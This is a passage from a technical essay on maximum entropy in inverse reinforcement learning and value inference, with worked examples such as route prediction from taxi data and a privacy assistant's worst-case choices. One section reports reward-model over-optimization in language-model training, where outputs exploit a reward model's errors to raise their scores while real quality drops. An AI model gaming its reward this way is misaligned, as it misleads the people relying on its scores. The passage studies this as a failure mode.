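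This guarantee doesn't depend on entropy, so it gives no reason to prefer maximum entropy to other ways of choosing a matching distribution. A learner that chose the matching distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, or picked one at random, would get the same expected reward.

The guarantee is also only that the imitator will equal the demonstrator, so if the driver wastes fuel, the imitator may waste just as much. It applies only to a system that reproduces the whole distribution, including its randomness. A system that took the fitted weight of 0.64 and always chose the route with the highest reward would drive 2 riverside miles on every trip, so its features would no longer match the driver's and the guarantee would no longer apply.

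The guarantee fails when the reward depends on something nobody measured. Suppose the route without riverside road passes a school, and the driver never takes it for that reason. The driver takes the one-mile route on 60 percent of days and the two-mile route on the rest, which still averages 1.4 miles. An imitator that follows the maximum-entropy distribution matches this average but passes the school on 15 percent of trips. If each pass lowers the reward by 10 units, the imitator does 1.5 units worse per trip than the driver, even though it matches the driver's average on every measured feature.

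This can happen even when nothing is hidden. Suppose instead that the driver wants some riverside road every day but does not care how much. The feature is the right one, but the reward is no longer proportional to it. The driver gets some riverside road on every trip, while the imitator gets it on only 85 percent of trips.

A designer could fix the school example by counting passes of the school, and the riverside example by recording whether a trip includes any riverside road. Each added feature makes the result depend less on the entropy rule. But the designer has to think of the feature first, and Arora and Doshi list the choice of features among the main sources of error in inverse reinforcement learning. The observed averages also have sampling error because they come from a limited number of trips.

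### The Pittsburgh taxi study

If entropy cannot raise the guaranteed reward, any benefit must come from elsewhere. Ziebart and colleagues tested for a benefit in route prediction. They divided their taxi records into about 13,000 trips and discarded the roughly 30 percent that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model received a trip's start and destination and had to predict the route through a network of over 300,000 road segments.

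| Model | Route distance shared with the true route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

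Maximum margin planning searches for weights that give the recorded routes a higher score than the alternatives by a clear margin. The action-based model, which Ramachandran and Amir had used for Bayesian inference, gives each turn a probability that depends on the best reward available after it.

The maximum-entropy model did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues found the improvements statistically significant. It beat the action-based model's most likely route by a modest 1.5 percentage points of distance and 2.6 points of matched trips. The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model typically gave the true route almost three times as much probability as the action-based model did. The two models also divide probability differently among equally good routes, which Ziebart and colleagues illustrate with three paths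 between two points.

These scores measure how well a model predicts where taxis go. They don't establish whether the fitted weights match what the drivers care about, because the study had no independent record of the drivers' values. For instance, the fitted reward includes a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for every road segment. Drivers may dislike complicated routes, or the penalty may reflect delays at junctions that the other features miss. Both explanations predict the same routes, but the right advice for a driver in a city where junctions cause no delay would depend on which one is true.

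The study also fitted one set of weights, called a collective utility function, to all 25 drivers. If half the drivers loved highways and half avoided them, the fitted highway weight could be near zero and describe none of the drivers. Choosing the fastest route reproduced 72 percent of the distance, so much of a taxi's route is predictable without learning anything about the driver.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

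In the taxi study, a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. In many other settings the same action can have several outcomes, and the entropy of a path then has two sources. Gleave and Toyer write it as a sum:

entropy of paths = entropy of the outcomes + entropy of the choices.

The person controls only their choices. A learner that maximizes the total entropy of choices and results will favour actions with unpredictable results, because these add entropy too. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra entropy "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies toward the most random parts of the environment.

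Ziebart and colleagues saw the difficulty in 2008 and offered an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. It multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of each random outcome along the path. Gleave and Toyer use a simplified example from Ziebart's thesis to show how this approximation goes wrong. A traveller can take a long, safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100.

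Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of exp(1), the lucky shortcut half of that, and the disaster almost nothing. After normalization, the formula predicts that the traveller takes the safe route two-thirds of the time, takes the shortcut successfully one-third of the time and almost never meets disaster. No one could behave this way, since half of all shortcuts end badly. The formula assumes that the traveller can choose good luck for a small penalty. With enough discounting of later rewards, it even predicts the shortcut more often than the safe route.

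The error also distorts what the learner infers about values. Suppose a person always takes the safe route because they fear the disaster. In the path formula, a worse disaster does not make the lucky shortcut any less likely, so fear of disaster cannot explain the person's choice. The learner would have to attribute it to something else, such as a dislike of short routes.

In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed counting only the randomness in the choices, given what the person knows when making each one. This causal entropy is

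Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ. The learner still matches the feature counts, but now maximizes this sum. The solution comes from working backward from the end of the task:

Q(s, a) = reward of a in s + average of V over the situations that may follow,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of an action. V is a soft maximum of the Q values, close to the largest when one action is clearly best and somewhat above it when several are about equally good. Because Q averages over outcomes before any exponential is taken, a possible disaster lowers an action's value in proportion to its probability. The shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe route, so the probability of choosing the shortcut is less than one in 10²¹.

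The two methods are identical when outcomes are certain, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, so the taxi results remain valid. When outcomes are random, the path-entropy solution may not be consistent with the environment's probabilities, according to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024). Gammelli and colleagues still give the path formula for random environments.

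### One fitted reward, not a belief over rewards

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers a distribution over trajectories, but people often describe it as producing a belief about rewards. Arora and Doshi introduce methods of this kind as a way to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions", although they go on to describe Ziebart's method correctly. Gammelli and colleagues write that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning "aims to find a distribution over reward functions", but their equations maximize the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and then fit a single vector of weights.

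The riverside example shows why the description is wrong. If the driver averages 1.4 miles, the method returns a weight of 0.64 and the probabilities 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554, whether the average comes from 10 trips or 10,000. But a learner should become more certain about the driver's values as trips accumulate. If the exponential formula correctly describes the driver and all weights start out equally plausible, the standard deviation of the learner's belief about the weight would be roughly 0.43 after 10 trips and 0.014 after 10,000. The spread of the path distribution reflects how varied the driver's trips are, not how uncertain the learner is about the reward.

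Learning a belief over rewards requires a Bayesian method such as Ramachandran and Amir's. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out that the inverse reinforcement learning methods applied to real-world tasks generally learn a single estimate of the reward. They developed a Bayesian method that can learn from the raw images of two Atari games.

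One small test shows how much uncertainty a single estimate of the reward can leave out. On a grid of nine squares, the learner saw five demonstrations of a walk to a goal worth 100 that avoided an obstacle worth −30. For five of the squares, an accurate sampling method estimated the reward with a standard deviation between 40 and 64, while an earlier method designed to be faster reported less than 0.2. A system relying on the earlier method would act confidently in squares where the demonstrations had taught it almost nothing about the reward.

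Maximum entropy could in principle also be used to form a belief about rewards, but the learner would need to know averages of the reward weights. Recorded trips provide averages of feature counts, which constrain the weights only if we assume something about how people choose.

Fitting several rewards does not produce a belief about one person either. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort demonstrations into groups, use maximum entropy to fit separate weights to each group, and estimate each group's share of the data. Their test used 20 unlabelled paths across a grid from two simulated travellers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks. The estimated shares would be a sensible starting belief about which type a newcomer from the same population is, but each type still has only one fitted set of weights.

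Their method is also meant to identify which squares are forbidden. It correctly marked the water squares, which neither traveller could enter, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary squares that neither happened to visit. This mistake comes from the exponential formula. Forbidding a square that no recorded path crosses removes unused paths from Z, which makes every recorded path more probable. A threshold is therefore needed to stop the method from forbidding every unvisited square.

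### Exp(reward) as a model of noisy choice

The exponential formula has another interpretation, as a description of how people choose. On Jaynes's account, it is a cautious forecast by someone who knows only the average feature counts, and it involves no theory of how drivers make decisions. But one can also suppose that people tend to choose what they value most, that they make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality and usually write it as

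P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice).

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option.

Both interpretations lead to the same fitted weights, since the weights that enforce the averages also maximize the likelihood of the data. Inaccurate predictions could prove the model of human error wrong, because it is a factual claim about people, but a forecast based on limited information can be reasonable even if it turns out to be inaccurate. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer holds when the reward is not a weighted sum of features. A system that uses a neural network as its reward function therefore has to rely on the claim about people, though they add that this appears to work well in practice.

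In a hypothetical case, a person wants to keep their data private but clicks "accept all" on 70 percent of cookie banners because that button is larger. With β set to 1, the noisy-choice model infers that the person values sharing data about 0.85 more than refusing, which is log(0.7/0.3). More observations would only strengthen this conclusion, because the person's error is systematic.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes the theory behind such failures. Since behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases, a method must either assume how people choose or learn this from other data. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong assumption almost always leads to a wrong reward. They also found that a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality learns the right optimal policies from unlimited data only if people take the best action more often than any other, which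 the person with the cookie banners does not do.

People who are still learning what they like are another difficult case. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimize, not learning or exploration. A newcomer who has never heard of the riverside road will not drive on it, and under the noisy-choice model, this will count as evidence of indifference or dislike. The paper instead models the person as having an estimate of their own reward that improves with experience. It assumes that the total error in this estimate grows more slowly than time, so the average error shrinks toward zero. Misleading early choices then need not ruin the inference.

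An error in β alone is much less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an expert whose β differs from the learner's assumption looks exactly like an expert with a rescaled reward. If the learner assumes a β of 1 and the riverside driver's β is 0.5, the true weight is 1.28 instead of 0.64. The paper finds that the expert's apparent shortfall from optimal behaviour grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors have little effect.

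Rescaling every weight by the same positive factor does not change which route is best, but it matters when a system compares the fitted reward with something on another scale, such as a toll in dollars or a second person's reward. If the system assumes the same β for everyone, it will underestimate how strongly more erratic people feel and may count their interests too little.

### Entropy bonuses in policy training

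Reinforcement learning also uses entropy in the opposite direction, when designers already have a reward and want to train a policy on it. They add a bonus for randomness to the objective:

expected reward + α × entropy of the policy's actions.

The coefficient α sets the weight on varied actions relative to reward. The entropy bonus makes a program more likely to keep trying different actions and can make training smoother. The best policy under this objective again has probabilities proportional to exp(reward/α). But the reward is now an input, and no data about a person constrain the distribution.

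Language-model developers have a practical reason to care whether such a bonus makes training safer. They often train a model against a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people prefer. If training goes too far, the answers exploit the reward model's mistakes, so their scores rise while their real quality falls, a problem called over-optimization. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the relative entropy between the trained model and a copy saved before this stage of training, which keeps the two similar.

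In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus could replace that penalty. They trained two small language models (1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) to write summaries and had GPT-4o mini compare these with reference summaries.

At the learning rate where the usual penalty works well, the smaller model over-optimized with every entropy coefficient tested. At a tenth of that rate, the successful runs won about 50 to 55 percent of comparisons, up from 30 to 35 percent before this stage of training. But a run with no entropy bonus also won about 50 percent, so the lower learning rate probably explains most of the improvement. The larger model over-optimized in every run and never beat its starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate at which the usual penalty gave strong results.

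Entropy rose during the runs that over-optimized and declined in the good ones, which led Çağatan and Akgün to conclude that the entropy bonus makes the problem worse. The correlation alone does not establish this, because a deteriorating model may become more random for other reasons. They also tried rewarding low entropy, which prevented over-optimization in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one.

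The usual penalty pulls the model back toward text that the reference copy would plausibly write, where the reward model is more reliable, whereas an entropy bonus pushes the model toward making all possible strings of text equally likely, even though most of them are nonsense.

The experiments covered only two small models and one summarization task. The same paper shows that Simple Preference Optimization, a successful method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, is mathematically a form of maximum-entropy training. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and a built-in target margin between good and bad answers provide the stability that the bonus does not. Each failed run trained on a single reward model as if it were correct, and making a policy's answers more random does not represent doubt about the reward, so the failures are not evidence against maximum-entropy beliefs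 about values.

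## Worst-case loss, and how the loss changes the belief

Jaynes, like Shore and Johnson, asks what to believe before anyone knows how the belief will be used. The second position starts from how it will be used. An assistant with incomplete data will forward a message, report an estimate or pass on a forecast, and how well that turns out will depend on what the person values. On this view, the assistant should choose the act with the lowest expected loss in the worst case the data allow. If the act is to announce a forecast and the penalty is log loss, the result is again the maximum-entropy distribution. Other penalties give different beliefs, some of which look very committed.

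### The log loss game

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described the problem as a game between an observer and nature. The observer wants to transmit the outcomes of a system in as few symbols as possible, and chooses a code that assigns each outcome a string. Nature chooses the probabilities of the outcomes, which must agree with what the observer knows. Efficient codes give short strings to likely outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome of probability q is −log q, so the average message length is the expected log loss of a forecast. Topsøe assumed that nature makes the choice least favourable to the observer, and proved that the shortest average length the observer can guarantee equals the maximum entropy. Only the code matched to the maximum-entropy distribution achieves it.

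Nature is only a device for finding the worst case, since nobody supposes that a person's concern for privacy changes in order to increase an assistant's loss. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) nevertheless regard this game's equilibrium as a more basic principle than maximum entropy. The result was still not widely known, even for Shannon entropy, when Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses.

In the privacy example, the assistant announces three probabilities and nature picks t, the probability of weak concern, anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Suppose the assistant announces (0.05, 0.5, 0.45), which has the right average. Its log loss is 3.00 if the concern is weak, 0.69 if it is moderate and 0.80 if it is strong. The expected loss is 0.74 when t is 0 and rises to 1.46 when t is 0.3.

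The maximum-entropy forecast (0.154, 0.292, 0.554) has losses of 1.871, 1.231 and 0.591, which fall by 0.640 with each step up in concern. Its expected loss is therefore 1.871 minus 0.640 times the average concern. The data fix that average at 1.4, so the expected loss is 0.975 for every t.

### Why the two rules agree

The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose the data fix the average of f(X) at F, and let p\*(x) = exp(λf(x)) / Z be the maximum-entropy distribution. For every distribution P in the constraint set,

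E_P[−log p\*(X)] = log Z − λE_P[f(X)] = log Z − λF.

The right-hand side does not depend on P. Since p\* is in the set, we can set P = p\*, which shows that the right-hand side equals H(p\*), the entropy of p\*. Announcing p\* therefore has an expected loss of H(p\*) whichever distribution in the set is true.

Now take any other forecast q. Its worst case is at least as bad as its expected loss when p\* is the truth, and in that case the unique best forecast is p\* itself. So

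max over P of E_P[−log q(X)] ≥ E_p\*[−log q(X)] > E_p\*[−log p\*(X)] = H(p\*).

Every forecast other than p\* has a higher worst-case expected loss. The forecast p\* also has the highest entropy in the set. A distribution's entropy is at most the expected loss of announcing p\* when that distribution is true, and this loss equals the entropy of p\* for every distribution in the set.

A forecast can have the same expected loss for every t without minimizing the worst-case expected loss. The uniform forecast's expected loss is always 1.099, compared with 0.975 for the best forecast. Topsøe shows that departing from the best forecast raises the worst case by at least the relative entropy between the two forecasts. For the uniform forecast, that relative entropy is 0.124, exactly the difference between the two losses.

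The forecast also tolerates small errors in the data. Its expected loss rises to 1.04 if the true average is 1.3 and falls to 0.91 if the average is 1.5. If the data show only that the average is at least 1.4, the same forecast is still the safest.

Grünwald and Dawid state the result for constraint sets that are closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members. Sets defined by averages over finitely many outcomes meet both conditions. Topsøe does not require the set to be closed, but a set that isn't closed may contain no distribution that reaches the maximum entropy.

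Convexity of the candidate set matters more. Suppose the assistant learns that the right distribution is either (0, 0.6, 0.4) or (0.3, 0, 0.7). The first has the higher entropy, but announcing it risks an infinite loss, because it assigns weak concern zero probability and the second assigns it 30 percent. The safest forecast is still (0.154, 0.292, 0.554), a mixture of the two. Maximizing entropy finds this forecast only if such mixtures count as candidates too.

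### When log loss is the right penalty

Log loss is the natural penalty for someone who pays by the symbol to send messages. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives another case, a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests everything. Suppose there is a ticket for each level of concern, every ticket costs 1 unit, and the winning ticket pays 3. The gambler divides the capital among the tickets in the same proportions each round. Over many rounds, the capital grows at a rate of log 3 minus the expected log loss of those proportions.

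With the maximum-entropy proportions, the capital grows by about 13 percent a round for every t. With proportions of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, it could grow by 44 percent a round or shrink by 30 percent. But this advantage depends on playing many rounds. Grünwald notes that a gambler who plays once and wants the highest expected winnings should put everything on the most likely outcome. An assistant that serves one person whose concern for privacy never changes faces only one round.

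Grünwald and Dawid write that they do not want "to advocate or to criticize" maximum entropy or the worst-case rule. They warn that all worst-case rules have problems, and that the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also arises in their general theory. Their theorem gives people who already accept worst-case reasoning and log loss a reason to maximize entropy, but it does not justify either of those assumptions.

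### Generalized entropy

The generalized entropy of a distribution is the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows it, for a stated loss function:

H(P) = the minimum over acts a of E_P[L(X, a)].

Generalized entropy measures how hard a task remains once the probabilities are known. For log loss, it is Shannon entropy. Other losses give other measures of uncertainty, but in every case the generalized entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their separate values. This is because a person who knows which of the two distributions applies can do at least as well as one who does not.

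Grünwald and Dawid prove that the earlier agreement still holds after this change. Their basic result assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, the constraint set is closed and convex, and random choices between acts are allowed. The highest generalized entropy in the set then equals the lowest worst-case expected loss that any act can guarantee. Any act that achieves this minimum also minimizes expected loss under the distribution with the highest generalized entropy. They extend the result to many unbounded losses, including log loss, under further conditions.

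When the data fix the average of X, a shortcut is to find an act whose loss is linear in X and which is the best act for some distribution in the set. Its expected loss depends only on that average, so the earlier proof applies almost unchanged.

### One average, several beliefs

The privacy example has a different solution for each loss.

| Loss | Generalized entropy | Belief that maximizes it | Maximum | Safest act |
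|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ p log p | (0.154, 0.292, 0.554) | 0.975 | Announce this belief |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ p² | (0.133, 0.333, 0.533) | 0.587 | Announce this belief |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest p | (0.067, 0.467, 0.467) | 0.533 | Guess 1 a third of the time, otherwise 2 |
| Squared error | Variance | (0.3, 0, 0.7) | 0.84 | Report 1.4 |

The Brier score, a common way to grade weather forecasts, is the sum of the squared differences between each announced probability and the result, which is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. In the belief that minimizes the worst-case Brier score (the Brier belief), the probabilities rise in equal steps of 0.2, whereas in the Shannon belief they rise in equal ratios. Minimizing the sum of squared probabilities also gives the Brier belief, so that rule has the same worst-case justification under the Brier score that maximum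 entropy has under log loss.

The Brier belief can also assign zero probability to something the data allow. If the average were 1.8, the belief would be (0, 0.2, 0.8), with no chance of weak concern, even though the data would allow up to 10 percent. Log loss makes such a forecast unacceptable because the penalty is infinite if the concern turns out to be weak. The Brier score never exceeds 2, so a forecaster can accept the risk.

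Zero-one loss applies when the assistant has to name one level and loses 1 if it is wrong. Always guessing 2 could be wrong 60 percent of the time, and always guessing 1 could be wrong every time. Guessing 1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise has an error rate of 53.3 percent whatever t is. These proportions can't be read off the belief (0.067, 0.467, 0.467), because under it the two guesses are equally good and so every mixture of them seems equally good. Yet an even mixture could be wrong 65 percent of the time. Maximizing the entropy here narrows the choice to two guesses, but finding the right mixture takes a further calculation.

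Under squared-error loss, the worst-case belief is the most polarized one the data allow. The variance of X is 0.24 + 2t, which is largest when t is 0.3 and nobody is moderate. The best estimate is 1.4 for every t, so choosing this extreme belief doesn't change the estimate.

Absolute error does not single out one belief. Reporting 2 has an expected error of exactly 0.6 for every t, and no other report guarantees a lower one. The generalized entropy is at its maximum of 0.6 for every t from 0.1 to 0.3, so all the beliefs in that range tie.

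Each of these beliefs is least committal in the sense that it offers the least help with its own task. This is true even of (0.3, 0, 0.7), which gives no probability to the person being moderate. An estimate between 0 and 2 misses by more on average when everyone is at one end of the scale or the other. A single guess does worst when the two likeliest levels are tied. The best log-loss forecast does worst when Shannon entropy is highest. Someone who wants to avoid assuming that the task is easy will therefore choose a different belief for each task.

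This makes it hard to treat the results as descriptions of a person. An assistant that really believed (0.3, 0, 0.7) could never learn that the person was moderate. Grünwald suggests treating even the Shannon solution primarily as a strategy for a particular game. As an estimate of the truth, it may be "wrong yet useful", reasonable for only some predictions. It is reliable for a given task if the losses it predicts for each act are close to the true expected losses. By this test, the Shannon belief is reliable about the loss from reporting 2 under absolute error, because that loss depends only on the average. But it puts the chance that the person is moderate at 29 percent when the data allow anything from 0 to 60 percent, so it is unreliable about that chance.

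### A menu or a question

What the assistant should do can depend on that chance. In another constructed case, the assistant has to set how much of a person's calendar others can see. It can show a menu with two settings, lax and strict, or ask an open question. With the menu, people with weak or strong concern find the setting they want and lose nothing. People with moderate concern find neither setting acceptable, which is a loss of 1. Asking the open question gives everyone a loss of 0.4 in time and annoyance.

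The menu's expected loss is the probability of moderate concern, 0.6 − 2t, so the menu is the better choice if t is above 0.1.

| Basis for the choice | Cost of the menu | Cost of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon belief | 0.292 | 0.4 | Menu |
| Brier belief | 0.333 | 0.4 | Menu |
| Zero-one belief | 0.467 | 0.4 | Ask |
| Squared-error belief | 0 | 0.4 | Menu |
| Worst-case expected loss | 0.6 | 0.4 | Ask |

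Under the Shannon belief, the menu has a clearly lower expected loss, but that belief's worst-case guarantee covers only forecasts scored by log loss. An assistant that maximizes Shannon entropy and then minimizes expected loss risks a loss of 0.6, when it could have limited the loss to 0.4. Minimizing expected loss under the zero-one belief happens to lead to the safest act here, although that belief was designed for guessing.

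The decision has its own generalized entropy, the smaller of 0.6 − 2t and 0.4. It stays at its maximum of 0.4 for every t from 0 to 0.1, where asking is at least as good as the menu. A harsher rule would take the worst case over individual reward functions and count the menu's loss as 1, because the person might be moderate.

Asking is the safest choice, but not obviously the best one. If every t from 0 to 0.3 were equally likely, the menu's average loss would be 0.3, which is 0.1 lower than the average loss from asking. In the worst case, the loss from asking is 0.2 lower than the menu's. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely values of t near 0 are, and the worst-case rule leaves those probabilities out by design.

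### Loss or regret

Worst-case loss doesn't account for what the assistant gives up. If the person has strong concern, the menu would have had a loss of 0, so the entire 0.4 loss from asking was avoidable. Regret counts only the avoidable part of a loss, which is the amount above the loss of the best available act.

If the person is moderate, asking is the best act, and the menu has a regret of 0.6. If the person is not moderate, the menu is the best act, and asking has a regret of 0.4. The menu's expected regret is highest when moderate concern has its maximum probability of 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected regret of asking is highest when that probability is zero, which gives 0.40. An assistant that has to pick one act and minimizes worst-case expected regret therefore shows the menu, the reverse of its choice when it minimizes worst-case loss.

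The reversal is fragile, because regret can depend on options the assistant would never choose. Suppose the assistant could also apply a medium setting without asking, with a loss of 0 if the person is moderate and 1 otherwise. This option has a worst-case regret of 1, so the assistant rejects it. But it is the best option for a moderate person, so adding it raises the menu's regret in that case from 0.6 to 1, and the menu's worst-case expected regret to 0.6. Asking stays at 0.40, which is now the lowest. If the assistant minimizes worst-case loss instead, it asks with or without the medium setting.

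Regret also depends on how much the ideal chooser is assumed to know. The calculation above compares the assistant with someone who knows the person's actual level of concern. Grünwald and Dawid compare the decision maker with someone who knows only the true distribution. This makes the worst-case regrets 0.2 for the menu and 0.4 for asking, so the menu is again the better choice. If the assistant can choose at random, however, minimizing worst-case regret means offering the menu 40 percent of the time under the first comparison and two-thirds of the time under the second.

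For forecasts under log loss, the second kind of regret is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the announced one. It measures the extra symbols a sender uses because they don't know the true distribution, and information theorists call it redundancy. The redundancy-capacity theorem, from the 1970s, gives the smallest redundancy a forecaster can guarantee. If one of the possible distributions is drawn at random and an outcome is then drawn from it, the outcome gives some information about which distribution was drawn. The guaranteed redundancy equals the most information the outcome can give on average, over all ways of making the first draw. When some way of drawing achieves this maximum, the safest forecast is the mixture that weights each distribution by its probability of being drawn. Grünwald and Dawid prove a similar theorem for other losses.

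In the privacy example, this gives a forecast of about (0.163, 0.273, 0.563), with a worst-case regret of 0.33. The forecast mixes only the two ends of the line, with slightly more weight on the polarized end. The maximum-entropy forecast has a worst-case regret of 0.36, so guarding against loss and guarding against regret differ little under log loss.

Under the Brier score, regret is the squared distance between the true and announced probabilities, so the forecast with the smallest worst-case regret is the midpoint of the line, (0.15, 0.3, 0.55). Taking the midpoint seemed like another arbitrary alternative to maximum entropy, but it too is the safest choice for a particular purpose.

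### Averaging the corners

The midpoint of a line is also the average of its two ends. Kim and Ahn's *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019) builds a general method on such averages, as an alternative to Abbas's way of turning a ranking into utilities. Kim and Ahn object that Abbas's rule keeps the steps in utility equal whenever equal steps satisfy what a person says. For instance, it keeps them equal when someone ranks four outcomes and adds that each step up matters at least as much as the one before.

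Kim and Ahn instead choose the steps that minimize the sum of squared distances to the corners of the allowed set. This amounts to averaging the corners. Here the corners are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their average is (2/18, 5/18, 11/18).

| Outcome | Maximum-entropy utility | Centralized utility |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.39 |
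| Best | 1 | 1 |

The centralized utilities depend on the person's statement. In this case, they can also be interpreted probabilistically, because they equal the average utilities under a uniform belief over everything the statement allows.

In a second example, a person can say only that a gamble is worth between a 60 and a 70 percent chance of the best outcome. Maximum entropy selects exactly 60 percent, the bottom of the range, but Kim and Ahn would expect a value inside it.

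Averaging corners can go wrong too, since it gives every corner the same weight however close together they are. With four ranked outcomes and no other information, the average corner is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the person then says that the last step is at most 0.99. This replaces one corner with two new ones close to it, (0.01, 0, 0.99) and (0, 0.01, 0.99). The average for the last step rises from 0.33 to 0.495, even though the new information only rules out values above 0.99. A uniform belief over the allowed utilities would barely change. The method also returns a single set of utilities, with no indication of how uncertain they are. Kim and Ahn acknowledge that it is deterministic.

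### Log loss as a default

These results leave a problem for an assistant that has to form a belief before it knows what it will decide. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, consider this the normal situation and argue that log loss is the right loss to presume. They propose four conditions for a default loss. The loss should be zero when an agent fully believes something true, and it should rise as belief in that truth falls. It should depend only on the probability the agent gives to the truth. For two unrelated subjects, the losses should add up.

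Only log loss, or a positive multiple of it, satisfies all four conditions. The third condition makes the loss a function g of a single probability. If two unrelated truths have probabilities x and y, their joint probability is xy, so the fourth condition requires g(xy) = g(x) + g(y). Together with the first two conditions, this equation implies that g is a negative logarithm.

The first two conditions are hard to dispute for a forecast. The third is more doubtful when the possibilities lie on a scale, because it assumes that near misses are no better than complete misses. If a person's concern is strong, the forecasts (0.4, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) have the same log loss, because both give strong concern 60 percent. But the first leads to an estimate of 1.2 and the second to an estimate of 1.6, so an assistant that sets protection by the estimate does better with the second.

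The fourth condition fails when harms interact, which can happen between two subjects even when evidence about one has no bearing on the other. Revealing someone's home address and revealing when they are away may each do little damage, but revealing both exposes them to burglary. Harms can also overlap, as when one bad leak makes a person abandon the service and a second leak does no further harm.

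Accepting log loss doesn't fully settle the belief either, because the assistant also has to decide which statements to score. Landes and Williamson want to evaluate beliefs in all propositions, including "the concern is weak or moderate", and they show that different ways of weighting the propositions can produce different beliefs. If every proposition counts once in the privacy example, the safest belief is (0.145, 0.310, 0.545) instead of (0.154, 0.292, 0.554). They return to standard entropy by also requiring that beliefs not depend on the language used to express them.

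A second argument is that a forecast that does well under log loss also does well under many other losses. In *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, Painsky and Wornell (2018) study losses that are smooth, convex and proper (a loss is proper if the true probability minimizes its expected value). They prove that, for two possible outcomes, a forecast's regret under any such loss is at most a constant times its regret under log loss, and they extend the result to larger finite sets of outcomes. Keeping regret low under log loss therefore limits it under every loss of this kind. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) gives this as a reason to use log loss when nobody knows which measure will matter.

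The guarantee is only an upper bound, so the log-loss forecast need not be the best one for any other loss. The guarantee also does not cover decisions with a sharp threshold, such as guessing a level or choosing between a menu and a question, because their losses are not smooth. The next table shows how much this matters in the privacy example. It gives the worst-case expected loss of an assistant that adopts the Shannon belief and then chooses the best act under it.

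| Later task | Act chosen under the Shannon belief | Worst-case loss | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, log loss | Announce the belief | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Forecast, Brier score | Announce the belief | 0.622 | 0.587 |
| Estimate, squared error | Report 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Estimate, absolute error | Report 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guess the level | Guess 2 | 0.6 | 0.533 |
| Menu or question | Show the menu | 0.6 | 0.4 |

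The Shannon belief is a good default for forecasts and estimates. The squared-error belief would be a terrible default, since its log loss is infinite if the person is moderate. But the Shannon belief's worst-case loss is 13 percent above the minimum on the guessing task and 50 percent above it on the menu task. Choices between acting and asking are more like these two tasks than like forecasting.

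The assistant may not need a default. It can store the average of 1.4 and, when a decision arises, work out the safest act using the losses that apply. The case for log loss is stronger when the assistant has to give other people or programs a single forecast, without the data behind it and without knowing how they will use it.

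## Guarding against the worst values the data allow

The worst case so far has been a probability distribution over what a person might value. A stricter version of the rule uses no distributions. For each possible act, it finds the reward function in the feasible set under which that act does worst, then selects the act whose worst result is least bad. This differs from favouring the worst-off person in a group, because the reward functions are rival hypotheses about one person's values.

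The stricter rule suits choices and comparisons, which can exclude reward functions outright, better than averages, which often exclude none. In the privacy example, the average of 1.4 leaves all three levels of concern possible, so under this rule the average doesn't affect the result. An assistant scored by squared error would then report 1, which is never off by more than 1, instead of 1.4, which is off by 1.4 if the concern is weak.

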